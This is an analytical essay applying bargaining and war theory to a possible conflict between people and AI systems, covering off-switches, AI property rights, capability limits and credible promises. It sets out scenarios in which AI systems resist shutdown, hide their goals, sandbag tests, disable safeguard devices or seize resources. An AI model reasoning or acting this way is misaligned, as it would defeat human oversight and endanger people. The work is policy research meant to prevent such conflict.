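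Suppose AI systems will eventually have a 90 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources. They could then insist on the share they would expect from fighting, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which would leave people with at most 0.28. If people care about the distant future almost as much as the present, they do better by fighting than by settling in the early and middle stages, but not in the late one. Their reason to attack is strongest when they are least likely to feel threatened. This fits Levy's observation that a state far ahead of a growing rival may miss its safest moment to attack.

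But the table leaves out growth, which can reverse the result. Suppose AI systems would make the economy ten times as large, and people would lose this growth by shutting them down early. Fighting early would then leave people with 0.93 units on average. If they waited, AI systems could insist on 7.2 of the 10 units, leaving people with as much as 2.8, three times what they could expect from fighting.

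But AI systems might be less generous. If they offered as little as people would accept, people would get only what a late war was worth to them. With a 10 percent chance of winning, and 70 percent of the economy lost even if they won, that comes to 0.3 units. Waiting could therefore be worth anything from 0.3 to 2.8 units, and whether people have a reason to attack depends on the terms they expect later. Someone who expects people to prosper with a 1 percent share, as Barnett does, would wait, while someone who expects dispossession, as Wei Dai does, would want to act early, while a war would do little damage.

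### Bargains that would change the balance of power

As a compromise, AI systems might accept an off-switch, or people might let them improve themselves within limits. Goldstein argues that such bargains would be unusually difficult because they would change how much power each side has. A system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and people who permit self-improvement make their rival stronger. He compares this to a dispute over high ground that would give whichever side held it a military advantage.

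Suppose AI systems would have a 10 percent chance of winning a war if people held a working off-switch and a 60 percent chance if people did not, and that war would destroy a fifth of everything. People could expect to end up with 72 percent of the prewar total by fighting now. If they gave up the switch, AI systems could insist on 48 percent, so people could keep no more than 52 percent. Patient people would refuse to sell the switch, because AI systems could not credibly promise them enough in return.

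The switch would not necessarily cause a war. As long as it works, AI systems can expect only 0.08 from fighting, so they would tolerate it if they already held at least that much. The risk of war would arise if they grew stronger despite the switch. People might then offer them money, land or energy and keep the switch. But AI systems that accepted the offer would have to trust people not to switch them off later and take it all back.

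Compromise over AI self-improvement may be possible, though Goldstein thinks it is not, because even limited self-improvement would cause a limited shift in power. In Fearon's model, two sides can agree on limited shifts as long as each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. People would lose ground with each concession, but they would not be forced into a war. The danger is greater if improvements compound, so that a system allowed to take three steps can take the next thirty without permission. Allowing the first three would then be like letting an army cross the river between two capitals when crossing makes its victory certain.

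Both sides would also struggle to make promises that bind their successors. A developer may replace an AI system within months, and the new one might not honour its predecessor's promises. People change their governments every few years, and a new government might have campaigned on shutting the systems down. Goldstein's proposed remedies include capping the growth of AI capabilities and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions.

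### Disagreement about who would win

War can also begin because both sides think they will win. Goldstein lists seven reasons why the odds would be hard to judge in a war between people and AI systems. Tests measure AI capabilities poorly, and researchers do not understand well how the systems reach their decisions. AI systems often behave unexpectedly in new situations. They may decide far faster than people can. The fighting might be over data and networks instead of territory. Weapons that kill people, such as germs and poison gas, may do nothing to machines. Finally, nobody has fought such a war before.

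Difficulty in predicting who would win a war does not by itself make the two sides disagree, since they might be equally unsure and settle on similar odds. Goldstein replies that AI systems and people may analyse the same evidence in very different ways. He also expects people to be overconfident, because many will keep thinking of AI systems as obedient tools that could not win. Each side would also have an incentive to bluff, which works better when the other side knows little.

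The bargaining model shows how much disagreement it takes. Let *a* be the AI systems' estimate of their own chance of winning, and *b* people's estimate of the same chance. AI systems will accept no less than a(1 − d), and people no less than (1 − b)(1 − d). These demands add up to more than the whole when

a − b > d/(1 − d)

This is the same threshold as for a jump in power. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, a deal is impossible only if the two estimates differ by more than 25 percentage points. If people were certain of victory (b = 0), no bargain would be acceptable to both sides if the AI systems put their own chance of winning above 25 percent.

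Dai gave a more extreme example in the exchange under Leong's post, in which the AI side thinks it has a 99 percent chance of winning and people think they have a 50 percent chance. The estimates differ by 49 points, so a deal is possible only if war would destroy at least a third of everything.

Developers can run copies of an AI system through thousands of tests, which gives people a way to judge their opponent's strength that a general facing an enemy army doesn't have. The results are less informative if the system can tell it is being tested and has a reason to look weak.

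### Missing limits on a war

Goldstein's third cause concerns how a war would be fought. He describes a choice between limited and total war, with these payoffs to each side:

| | Other side limits the war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| You limit the war | 0.4 | 0 |
| You fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But holding back is the better choice for either side only if the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same (if q is that probability, 0.4q exceeds 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q) only when q is above one half). The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies become this confident through focal points. In the Korean War, for example, China and the United States confined their fighting to Korea.

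Such limits work best when both sides have something similar to protect. AI systems might have no civilians, cities or homeland, so people could offer them nothing equivalent in return for sparing human ones. Their data centres may be in human cities, where people could not attack them without killing other people. Goldstein concludes that a conflict might move towards total war even if both sides wanted to avoid it.

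The lack of symmetry is a serious problem, but AI systems trained on human writing would at least recognise the usual limits. People could also agree to spare certain things the systems have, such as a particular power station or a system's stored copies.

A lack of focal points makes a war worse once it has begun, but may also make war less likely to begin. If a limited war would destroy a tenth of the resources, a jump of just over 11 percentage points in one side's chance of winning can cause one. If both sides expect any war to become total and destroy half the resources, no jump is large enough to cause one. The lack of focal points therefore partly offsets the danger from power shifts, provided that both sides foresee the escalation. The danger is greatest when leaders wrongly expect a short, limited war.

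### Whether theories of war predict compromise

In comments under Leong's post in April 2024, Barnett and Dai disagreed about what the research on war implies. Goldstein wrote in a forum introduction to *Will AI and humanity go to war?* that their thread had partly inspired the paper.

Barnett expects rational parties to compromise if they have enough information and a way to negotiate. Economists routinely model people, firms and countries as caring nothing for one another, and war is rarely the normal outcome in these models. Barnett noted that most people expect genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, to trade with ordinary people even after becoming far more capable. Those who expect AI systems to behave differently usually cite the systems' different values. But in the standard models, parties avoid war because of what they would lose by fighting, even if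 they don't share values.

Dai had looked into the same literature and thought economists were "still pretty confused about war". The simplest model predicts that rational parties will settle, but wars happen, and researchers have not agreed on which more complicated model best explains them. Because many of those models predict war, Dai suggested that war might be the default in some sense. He saw no strong reason to defer to the literature over one's own judgement.

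Barnett agreed that war with AI systems was plausible, with a probability of perhaps more than 10 percent, but he did not think it was the default outcome. He argued that people are also irrational when they deal with one another, yet the vast majority live outside war zones at any given time. Replacing one irrational party with a rational one should not make war more likely. Dai answered that people can judge their chances against one another from a long record of wars, but they have no such record with AI systems. He thought a failure to guarantee the peace was an even more likely cause of war. Any guarantee would have to convince both sides and use fewer resources than it saved, and if AI systems proposed one, people might be unable to tell whether it was a trick.

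They also disagreed about whether empathy helps keep peace between people. Barnett pointed out that people presumably felt empathy in 1500, when war was more common, and suggested that wealth, trade and an older population might explain why war has declined. Dai replied that without empathy there would have been even more wars, both then and now.

Barnett is right that conflicting values do not by themselves predict war. But Fearon's model predicts peace only if the two sides roughly agree on their odds of winning a war and can keep their promises. Anyone who uses the model to forecast compromise has to show that both conditions would hold between people and AI systems, and Barnett mostly assumes they would. Dai gives good reasons for doubt, but they do not make war the default, because states have often stayed at peace without a reliable guarantee that promises would be kept. The model can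 be used to identify what could go wrong, but not to estimate how likely it is.

Greater intelligence would not necessarily solve the problem. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* argues that highly capable systems might still have conflicts that leave all of them worse off. A fight that is harmful by human standards might also do little harm by theirs.

### When one side can win at almost no cost

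Goldstein limits the argument to AI systems of roughly human power, because much weaker systems would pose little risk and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. He writes that bargaining models "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power widens.

Barnett argues the opposite, that the models hold however unequal the parties are. Formally he has a point, because the bargaining range is as wide as the fraction of resources war would destroy, so some deal exists whenever war destroys anything. But the range can be extremely narrow. If AI systems were certain to win and the war would destroy a thousandth of the resources, people could hope to keep at most a thousandth. AI systems might not bother to negotiate over so little, and even a small inconvenience from having people around could outweigh the benefit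 of a deal.

People might still be as rich as they are today with only a thousandth of a vastly larger economy, but they would keep that share only as long as AI systems would lose more than they gained by taking it.

Automation could also reduce what an attacker would lose by going to war with people. Most of the value in a modern economy comes from people's work, which a conqueror can't easily seize and may destroy by trying. Once machines do the work, the value is in land, minerals, power stations and the machines themselves. An attacker could take all of these without needing anything from their former owners.

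People do not need to fight or bargain with an AI system that they can switch off and that cannot resist. Preventive war becomes a real possibility only when AI systems are strong enough to resist and people still have a fair chance of winning. If AI systems passed through that stage within a few months, people might not have time to organise a war or a settlement.

### Language models in the roles of rising and declining states

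Researchers cannot observe a power transition between people and AI systems, but they can ask AI systems to simulate one between states. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in two-player games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

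On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The nine games without a deadline used either a scenario about the loyalty of allies or one of two power transition scenarios, in which a rising challenger confronted a declining hegemon.

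The models reasoned much as the theory predicts. Payne reports that in every power transition game, the models discussed closing windows of opportunity and the need to act before the balance shifted. Models playing declining states worried that looking weak would invite challenges everywhere. Across all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to where they had started, which made up about 7 percent of choices. The models recognised the first use of nuclear weapons as a special threshold, a focal point in Schelling's sense, but at least one side crossed it in 95 percent of games.

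Deadlines made a large difference to one model, GPT-5.2. It mostly held back in its four open-ended games against the other models and lost them all. In its eight games with a deadline, it escalated sharply as time ran out and won six. A party that expects no later chance may well behave this way, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

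These results are weak evidence about what AI systems would do on their own behalf, because the instructions supplied much of the motive. Claude justified one threat of a strategic nuclear strike by quoting a phrase from its instructions, "this opportunity may not come again", and Payne counts that phrase as evidence of reasoning about windows of opportunity. The declining state was also told that backing down would set off a cascade of challenges. One state in the game always had the role of aggressor, and in one of the two transition scenarios it was the declining state, so a model that attacked in that position was partly doing what its role required.

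The rules also rewarded escalation. Territory decided who won, and it moved towards whichever side had chosen the more extreme action. Nuclear strikes wore down both armies but did not shrink the territory, so in the bargaining model's terms, war destroyed almost nothing of what was at stake. The two sides could not end a game by agreeing to divide the territory. Under such rules, the theory would predict fighting between almost any two players.

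Payne answers the worry about prompting by noting that the three models behaved very differently in the same scenarios, and that each kept its distinctive style whichever state it played, so the instructions did not determine everything. But the models were playing human leaders in a story based loosely on the early Cold War and had nothing of their own to gain or lose, so this does not show that any of them wanted the territory. Twenty-one games are also too few to measure the differences between the models precisely.

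Games between copies of the same model are relevant to whether AI systems would form one party. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons against each other by the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 spent 40 turns in a stalemate and never went beyond nuclear threats. Neither pair joined forces, but they had no reason to in the game.

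## Legal rights, limits on growth and credible promises

As AI systems grew stronger, they would struggle to credibly promise to treat people fairly later, and people would struggle to credibly promise not to shut them down first. A proposal for keeping the peace can slow the power shift, give both sides more to lose from war or make promises enforceable. Letting AI systems own property might give both sides more to lose, because war would end their trade with each other, but it might also speed up the power shift.

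### Why a right not to be shut down may not be enough

Salib and Goldstein begin with present law, which lets a company delete or retrain any AI system it owns. A company would replace a system that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent, so the first system would have reason to resist. Because police and governments would back the company, the system would also have reason to act against people in general, and everyone would bear the risk of retaliation for a shutdown that benefits the company.

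The model has two players, people and AI systems. Each can either ignore the other or attack it. An attack is an attempt to permanently end the other's ability to pursue its goals. Shutting down or retraining an AI system counts as an attack by people.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, people 0 |
| AI systems ignore | AI systems 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

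Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side attacks, it gets 1,000 instead of nothing, and if the other side is peaceful, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and get 2,000 in total, when they could have had 6,000 if neither had attacked. Threats of punishment would not change an AI system's choice, because it already expects to be deleted.

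Salib and Goldstein chose this prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of conflict to escape. They acknowledge that other games might fit better, such as chicken, in which each side would rather give way than fight. They also exclude today's AI systems, which they think people can reliably control.

An obvious remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted or retrained. Their owners could still make them work almost entirely for human ends, so in this version of the game people choose between exploiting AI systems and leaving them alone, and AI systems choose between obeying and attacking. If people exploit and AI systems obey, people get 3,500 and AI systems get 1,500. AI systems prefer obeying because attacking would bring them only 1,000, and people prefer exploiting because leaving AI systems alone would bring them only 3,000. The arrangement is stable, but strangely,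 it would become dangerous if people stopped exploiting AI systems, because the systems could then gain 5,000 by attacking.

If a one-sided attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no version of the right can satisfy both sides. To keep AI systems from rebelling, the right must be worth more than 1,000 to them, and that comes out of what people would otherwise have taken. People then keep less than 2,999, so they would do better to leave AI systems alone for 3,000. But if they did, AI systems would attack.

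In general, if a one-sided attack brings the attacker W, the right has to transfer more than 1,000 but less than W − 3,000, which is possible only if W is above 4,000. If W is below 3,000, there is no dilemma, because nobody gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. If W is between 3,000 and 4,000, the bare right is useless. Making attacks somewhat less profitable can therefore remove a peaceful outcome.

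Even with favourable numbers, AI systems might doubt that the right would last, because people have to give something up for as long as they respect it and could repeal it. The right also does not weaken people's motive for preventive war.

### How repeated trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein propose private-law rights instead, because trade can benefit both sides. In their example, a buyer values some goods at 6, the seller values them at 1, and the price is 3. If no court will enforce the deal, each is tempted to take what the other hands over and give nothing back. Both foresee this, so they don't trade, and each ends up with 1. If a court makes cheats pay damages, a cheat ends up with 2 and an honest trader with 3, so the trade goes ahead.

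An AI system could design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. It would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue for harm so that its customers could not simply threaten it. Salib and Goldstein accept that humans and AI systems could not sign an enforceable contract never to fight, because if one side destroyed the other, there would be no court left to enforce it. They hope instead that many small contracts would make war unattractive.

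Each trade brings each side 3, so 1,667 trades bring 5,001, just more than a successful attack. From that point, the model favours peace.

But the model sets an attacker's total at 5,000, regardless of what it earned beforehand. The appendix has a three-round version in which a trade is worth 4 and a one-sided attack 10. Three trades bring 12, so both sides trade to the end. If an attacker kept the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18. Real attackers would probably keep their earlier profits, so only future trade can deter them. In the larger game, deterring an attack would always require another 1,667 trades still to come. If both sides could foresee the last trade, each would have a reason to attack just before it, and then to attack before the other did. Salib and Goldstein do note that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end.

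They also write that if the two sides valued later gains less than immediate ones, peace would generally take more trades. But with heavy enough discounting, no number of trades is enough. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later one is worth 95 percent as much as the one before, an endless series is worth only 3/0.05 = 60. The result therefore depends on how much the two sides trade each year. If the yearly discount factor is 0.95, each side has to gain 250 a year, which takes about 84 trades, to match an attack worth 5,000.

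Trust matters too. Even when trade pays better, a party that expects an attack should attack first, since that brings it 1,000 instead of nothing. Let T be the value of future trade to each side and q the chance that the other side keeps the peace. Trading is the better choice when qT is greater than 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), or

q > 1,000/(T − 4,000)

| Value of future trade to each side | Chance of peace needed |
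|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 24,000 | 5% |

At 1,667 trades, each side would have to be almost certain that the other would cooperate. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could help build this confidence even if it could not change the payoffs. By granting AI systems rights, people would show that they understood the gains from trade and intended to cooperate.

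Trade seems to reduce violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But the people in these studies had lasting reasons to trade with each other, and AI systems might not have such reasons to trade with people.

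### Whether AI systems would still need people

AI systems might at first trade with people for land, chips or power stations, but this trade could end once the AI systems had bought what they wanted. After that, people would need to sell their work.

People could find buyers for their work even if AI systems were better at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and can do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the taxes herself would cost $500 in lost fees. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI system that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might likewise hire people to look after its servers if doing that work itself would take computing time away from the search.

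Whether an AI system would hire people would depend on which resource it was short of. Suppose a robot needs an hour of chip time to make a repair, and the system could use that hour to find primes it values at 50. If a technician will do the repair in return for food and medicine worth 10 to the system, the system gains by hiring the technician. But if energy is the scarce resource, and the technician's food, home and journey to work use more of it than the robot does, the system will use the robot. Salib and Goldstein conclude that an AI system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

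Greater intelligence would not necessarily cause this. A more capable system might build fusion reactors and make energy plentiful, so that chips became the limit again. Salib and Goldstein also argue that the more valuable an AI system's time becomes, the more it gains by leaving less valuable work to people.

That gain could still be trivial, because comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not that either gains much. If AI systems' own output grew a thousandfold while human technicians saved them only ten times as much as before, the gain from trading with people would be a hundredth as large relative to that output. Human work could instead keep its importance, as some of it did in the twentieth century, unless AI systems found good substitutes for it. As farms and factories became more efficient, their goods became cheap and their share of the economy fell,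 while services that depended on slow human work took up a larger share.

### Whether property rights would speed up the shift

AI systems that could keep their earnings could reinvest them, buy more chips and grow stronger. Suppose their chance of winning a war would rise from 10 to 90 percent over 60 years if their owners took everything they earned, but over 20 years if the AI systems had property rights. Suppose also that war would destroy a fifth of all resources and that the yearly discount factor is 0.98. By the earlier test for steady shifts, peace is possible only if a rise of this size takes at least 47 years. In this example, property rights would therefore rule out a peace that is possible without them.

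But rights would also create trade, which a war would end. For the 20-year shift to pass the test, war would have to cost about a third of the wealth that peace would bring, instead of a fifth. Trade between people and AI systems would therefore have to supply at least 17 percent of that wealth, and keep doing so as AI systems improved. These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for property rights depends on trade raising the cost of war faster than property strengthens AI systems.

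Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would increase the risk only if the AI systems that received them were strong enough to threaten people but not to overwhelm them, could use the rights to gain power, and gained so much that they no longer feared a war or needed trade. Salib and Goldstein's model already predicts war without rights, so even then rights could delay war and make it worse but could not make it more likely.

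This answer depends on the payoffs in the first game. Someone who thinks people could often control AI systems that lack rights may expect peace in many cases where Salib and Goldstein expect war. A later war may also be worse, even if it is less likely. For example, if people face a 30 percent chance of war now and a 50 percent chance of losing it, their overall chance of defeat is 15 percent. If rights cut the chance of war to 20 percent but raise the chance of losing it to 90 percent, the overall chance of defeat rises to 18 percent.

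To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems might have to get human oversight before improving themselves, stay away from weapons and political influence, and even avoid getting better at jobs that people still do best. Regulators could require them to record how they use computing power and to hand over copies of themselves for inspection. An AI system with property would have something to lose from a fine, and courts could base the fine on how much a violation helped the system escape control, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any general right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private.

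A second safeguard would make victory less valuable to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein suggest a device that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if people were losing a war. Suppose AI systems' chance of winning is about to jump from 30 to 90 percent, and war would destroy 20 percent of the resources. People can expect 56 percent of the total if they fight now, but can keep at most 28 percent if they wait. If the device would leave victorious AI systems with only 40 percent of the total, they could later insist on only 90 percent of that, or 36 percent. People could then keep up to 64 percent, which gives them a reason to wait. But AI systems would have a strong incentive to disable the device first, and a false alarm could be ruinous.

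Matthew Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that legal freedom would make AI systems more honest, because a system whose owner can delete it at any moment has a strong reason to hide its goals. An AI system of roughly human ability whose only goal was to acquire paperclips, for example, could buy them openly if it could own property, and it would risk losing its income if it turned to theft or violence. Barnett adds that the policy would do little harm if AI systems shared human goals, since they could give their earnings away.

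Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that a system with property would still want whatever the law continued to forbid. Byrnes imagines one that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of being caught. If it would lose everything when caught, its expected wealth after the crime is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now. To deter a system that cares only about its expected wealth, the chance of catching it would have to be above 50 percent. Byrnes also thinks AI systems could gain as a group by taking people's property and would be clever enough to organise it.

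Barnett is right that AI systems with something to lose would have less reason to rebel than systems facing deletion. But Byrnes's example shows that having something to lose is not enough to stop them from breaking the law if they can gain more that way and are unlikely to be caught.

### Courts, responsibility and timing

Companies obey courts largely because the state is stronger than they are. If AI systems became stronger than the state, courts could enforce only the rulings that AI systems were willing to accept. The law would then do little to protect people unless AI systems still valued trade with them.

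While people remain stronger, the same problem threatens AI systems. Salib and Goldstein recall that the Portuguese Inquisition extorted money from rich Jewish merchants by threatening to arrest them. Many merchants disappeared, along with the money they owed, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese traders. Governments could similarly tax away AI systems' earnings or repeal their rights, but they would then lose the benefits of trade.

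Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AI systems rights too early than too late. They think rights should come no later than the arrival of systems strong enough to threaten people, a moment that may be hard to recognise. Early rights would also be a more convincing signal, since people would be giving up profits they could easily have taken by force. The only limit on how early is that AI systems should be able to use the rights to their own advantage. Otherwise they might agree to bad bargains, as some chatbots have by granting absurd discounts. The law protects children from such bargains.

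The main worry about granting AI systems rights early is that people could not withdraw them once the systems had become part of the economy. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would quickly unite to withdraw the rights after a frightening attack. This reply weakens their other argument, because AI systems have less reason to trust people who can easily withdraw the rights. Yet an early mistake could be permanent if the rights are hard to withdraw. A law might allow withdrawal only after an attack, but a government that feared decline would have a strong motive to find a pretext.

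Another objection is that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. For example, a developer might blame a harmful system that had no money to pay its victims. The law could reduce this risk by keeping developers liable as well, or by making AI systems carry insurance. But insurance would not settle who ought to answer for a machine's actions, which is also part of the objection. The objection also doesn't address how people could keep the peace with systems they can no longer control, which is the situation Salib and Goldstein have in mind.

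### Limits on how capable AI systems become

Limiting AI capabilities would directly limit the shift in power. Goldstein favours slowing the growth of capabilities and restricting how much AI systems are used to improve other AI systems. Slower growth would give people more time to strengthen themselves, find allies or reach a settlement. It might also make them less afraid, since leaders often judge how powerful a rival will become by how fast it is rising.

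Slowing growth may not be enough. If AI systems' chance of winning would otherwise rise from 10 to 90 percent in 20 years, halving the pace would stretch the rise to 40 years, still short of the 47 needed in the earlier example. A ceiling would be safer, because if AI systems' chance of winning never rose above 35 percent, it would shift by at most 25 percentage points, and even extremely patient parties could find a peaceful division.

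People could impose a limit without having to trust AI systems, provided they acted while they were still in control. They would have to trust one another, though, because a company or country that secretly broke the limit could get ahead of those that kept it.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such an agreement on 30 November 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape control if it were far beyond human understanding.

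Their limit applies to the gap between AI systems and people. If people became more capable at the same rate as AI systems, the balance of power need not shift. But the strength of the limit depends on the companies that decide when to loosen it, and they would profit from doing so.

The companies would also need a way to measure the gap. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested basing limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. Developers can calculate perplexity with little computation for any model that assigns probabilities to text, and they can compare models if they use the same text and adjust for how each model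 divides it into pieces.

But perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, can make it much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could use it to build a more capable system while keeping to the limit. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they could do in a war.

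If companies could game the measure used to enforce a limit on growth, the problem of hidden weapons would return. A government might attack a rival that was keeping to the limit because it could not verify that the rival was doing so.

Even if people kept AI systems from becoming smarter than humans, those systems could still save nearly everything they earned and run millions of copies of themselves. To control a shift caused by AI-held wealth, people would also have to limit what AI systems could own or how many copies they could make.

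### Votes for AI systems

AI systems' private-law rights might not be safe if only people could change them. Voting would let AI systems defend their property, much as it let the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model secure what the rich had only promised them. Salib and Goldstein take this argument seriously but make no firm recommendation. They point out that foreign companies and resident foreigners usually cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would drive away useful trade. To the extent that politics is a contest over public money, votes for AI systems would also give them more only by giving others less.

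Goldstein is more favourable. Democracies have rarely fought each other, so giving AI systems citizenship in existing democracies, or creating a separate democratic state for them, might lower the risk of war. Citizenship could also lead AI systems to identify with their countries instead of with one another. A separate state would have borders, which could help both sides keep a war limited. Goldstein mentions Antarctica as a possible site.

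It is hard to know whether the democratic peace would hold if AIs could vote. One common explanation for it is that voters suffer from war and so restrain their leaders. AI voters with backup copies might have much less to fear.

Citizenship raises a simpler problem because software can be copied. In a country with 100 million human voters, the owner of a data centre could create an AI majority. The law could instead give AI systems a fixed share of seats, but even 10 percent would often decide the outcome if two human parties held 46 and 44 percent. Giving AI systems the vote would make people's promises to them more credible, but it would also help them change the rules that protect people. South Africa's negotiators dealt with a similar problem by giving guarantees to the side that was losing power.

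### What makes a strong party's promise believable

If AI systems became the stronger side, people's safety would depend on whether the systems could make binding commitments. States could face the same problem with one another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could reassure its rivals if it were about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. Reassuring them would be in America's interest, because rivals that feared for their survival might attack first.

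Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. A penalty large enough to matter today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Intentions also change. Even if rivals believed the present government, they might expect power to corrupt it, or doubt its successors.

They compare four kinds of cost that a state can accept to make its promise more convincing.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
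|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Avoids the cost | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later | None | Maintaining a foreign base |
| Reducible cost | Now | Recovers some or all of it | Assets held by a third party as a bond |

Sunk and instalment costs are nearly useless for reassurance. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, because it can exploit its advantage later. It will therefore accept any cost that a peaceful state would accept, and then break its promise. Suppose breaking the promise would gain it 100. It would still gain that 100 if it had already spent 60 on reassurance. A penalty of 60 for breaking the promise would reduce the gain to 40, and only a penalty of at least 100 would eliminate it.

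A damaged reputation is unlikely to do that much harm. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries may have little influence over a state that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest think a bond is more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to attack two targets at once.

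Other devices would take away the ability to attack. Engineers might build weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack, or that shut down when they crossed a border. Rivals would need to verify that these weapons made up most of the arsenal and that nobody could fool their sensors. Training AI models to refuse to help with aggression would be less reliable, because anyone with access to a model can easily undo that training. A model that kept its own promise might still help build a successor that broke it.

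Patell and Guest think it is very difficult to make a fully credible promise if rivals are certain that America wants to dominate them and will. Real rivals would probably be unsure of both, so a modest increase in their confidence might prevent an attack. The reassurance might also need to last only until the rivals caught up.

Their point about bonds implies that AI systems would have to put up assets worth at least as much as everything people own to remove the temptation to take it. In the earlier example with growth rates of 3 and 30 percent, that would take about 95 percent of AI systems' wealth in year 20 but only 9 percent in year 30. A bond gets easier to afford as the gap widens, but it also gets harder to enforce, because people would have to keep hold of it against a much stronger opponent. AI systems would also have to trust people not to seize it without cause, since there might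 be no neutral third party to hold it.

Smaller deals could begin much sooner, while people are still the stronger side. Suppose an AI system has secret goals and a 10 percent chance of escaping its developer, and that escape would be worth 100 to it, so an attempt is worth 10 on average. If the developer offers it 15 to reveal its goals instead, it should accept only if it thinks the developer is more than two-thirds likely to keep its promise. If the offer is 30, the likelihood only has to be above one-third. A developer that the AI system doesn't trust therefore has to offer much more.

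At present a developer could break such a promise without penalty because, as Salib and Goldstein explain, an AI system cannot enforce a contract or keep what it earns. An independent trust might hold the money and spend it on the system's behalf, but the system would still have to believe that the offer was real. Developers routinely test AI systems with invented situations, so a system might reasonably mistake a real offer for another test.

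## What people could keep as their share shrank

A peaceful settlement can leave the weaker side with almost nothing. In Fearon's model of gradual concessions, a state can give up its territory piece by piece until none is left, without ever fighting. People could likewise avoid a war with AI systems through repeated concessions and still end up poor.

### What a war would cost the stronger side

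As in the bargaining model, if purely self-interested AI systems were certain to win a war against people, they would leave people at most the fraction of resources that the war would destroy.

The fraction of the economy that a war would destroy would probably shrink as AI systems grew stronger, but the amount matters more to people than the percentage. Destroying 2 percent of today's economy does as much damage as destroying 0.2 percent of one ten times as large, so the maximum people could hope to keep is the same in both cases. Their living standards could therefore survive a steep fall in their share, as long as a war would still do as much damage as before.

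Barnett has suggested that people might be well off with as little as 0.01 percent of the world's resources. For that share to match everything people have today, the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold, which would take about 35 years at 30 percent a year. Until then, people would need a larger share to have as much as they do now.

The blogger charlesd353, in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, argued that trade alone would not guarantee people a good life once AI systems outcompeted their labour. The same writer later granted Barnett's view that AI systems would rather negotiate than fight, but asked whether the bargain would be worth having. The writer estimates that even at the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, everyone would need more than 5 percent of the world's land. The exact share depends on what counts as land, since 8.3 billion people would occupy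 6.4 million square kilometres, which is about 4 percent of all land and 6 percent of the land that is not ice or desert. People now farm about 44 percent of habitable land and would need years to manage with much less.

To secure even 5 percent, people would have to be able to make AI systems lose at least that much in a war. The writer doubts they could. An attacker might need very few resources to spread a disease, poison water or destroy food supplies. People could threaten to wreck the resources they were bargaining over, but if AI systems had spread widely enough, even every nuclear weapon on Earth might not do enough damage.

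The writer adds that AI systems seeking to expand would value resources most at the beginning, when they could reinvest them. But leaving people a fixed amount might delay such systems only a little. Suppose an AI economy growing 30 percent a year left people with 5 percent of its starting resources. It would reach any given size only about ten weeks later than if it had taken everything, so it would lose more time in a war that set it back three months.

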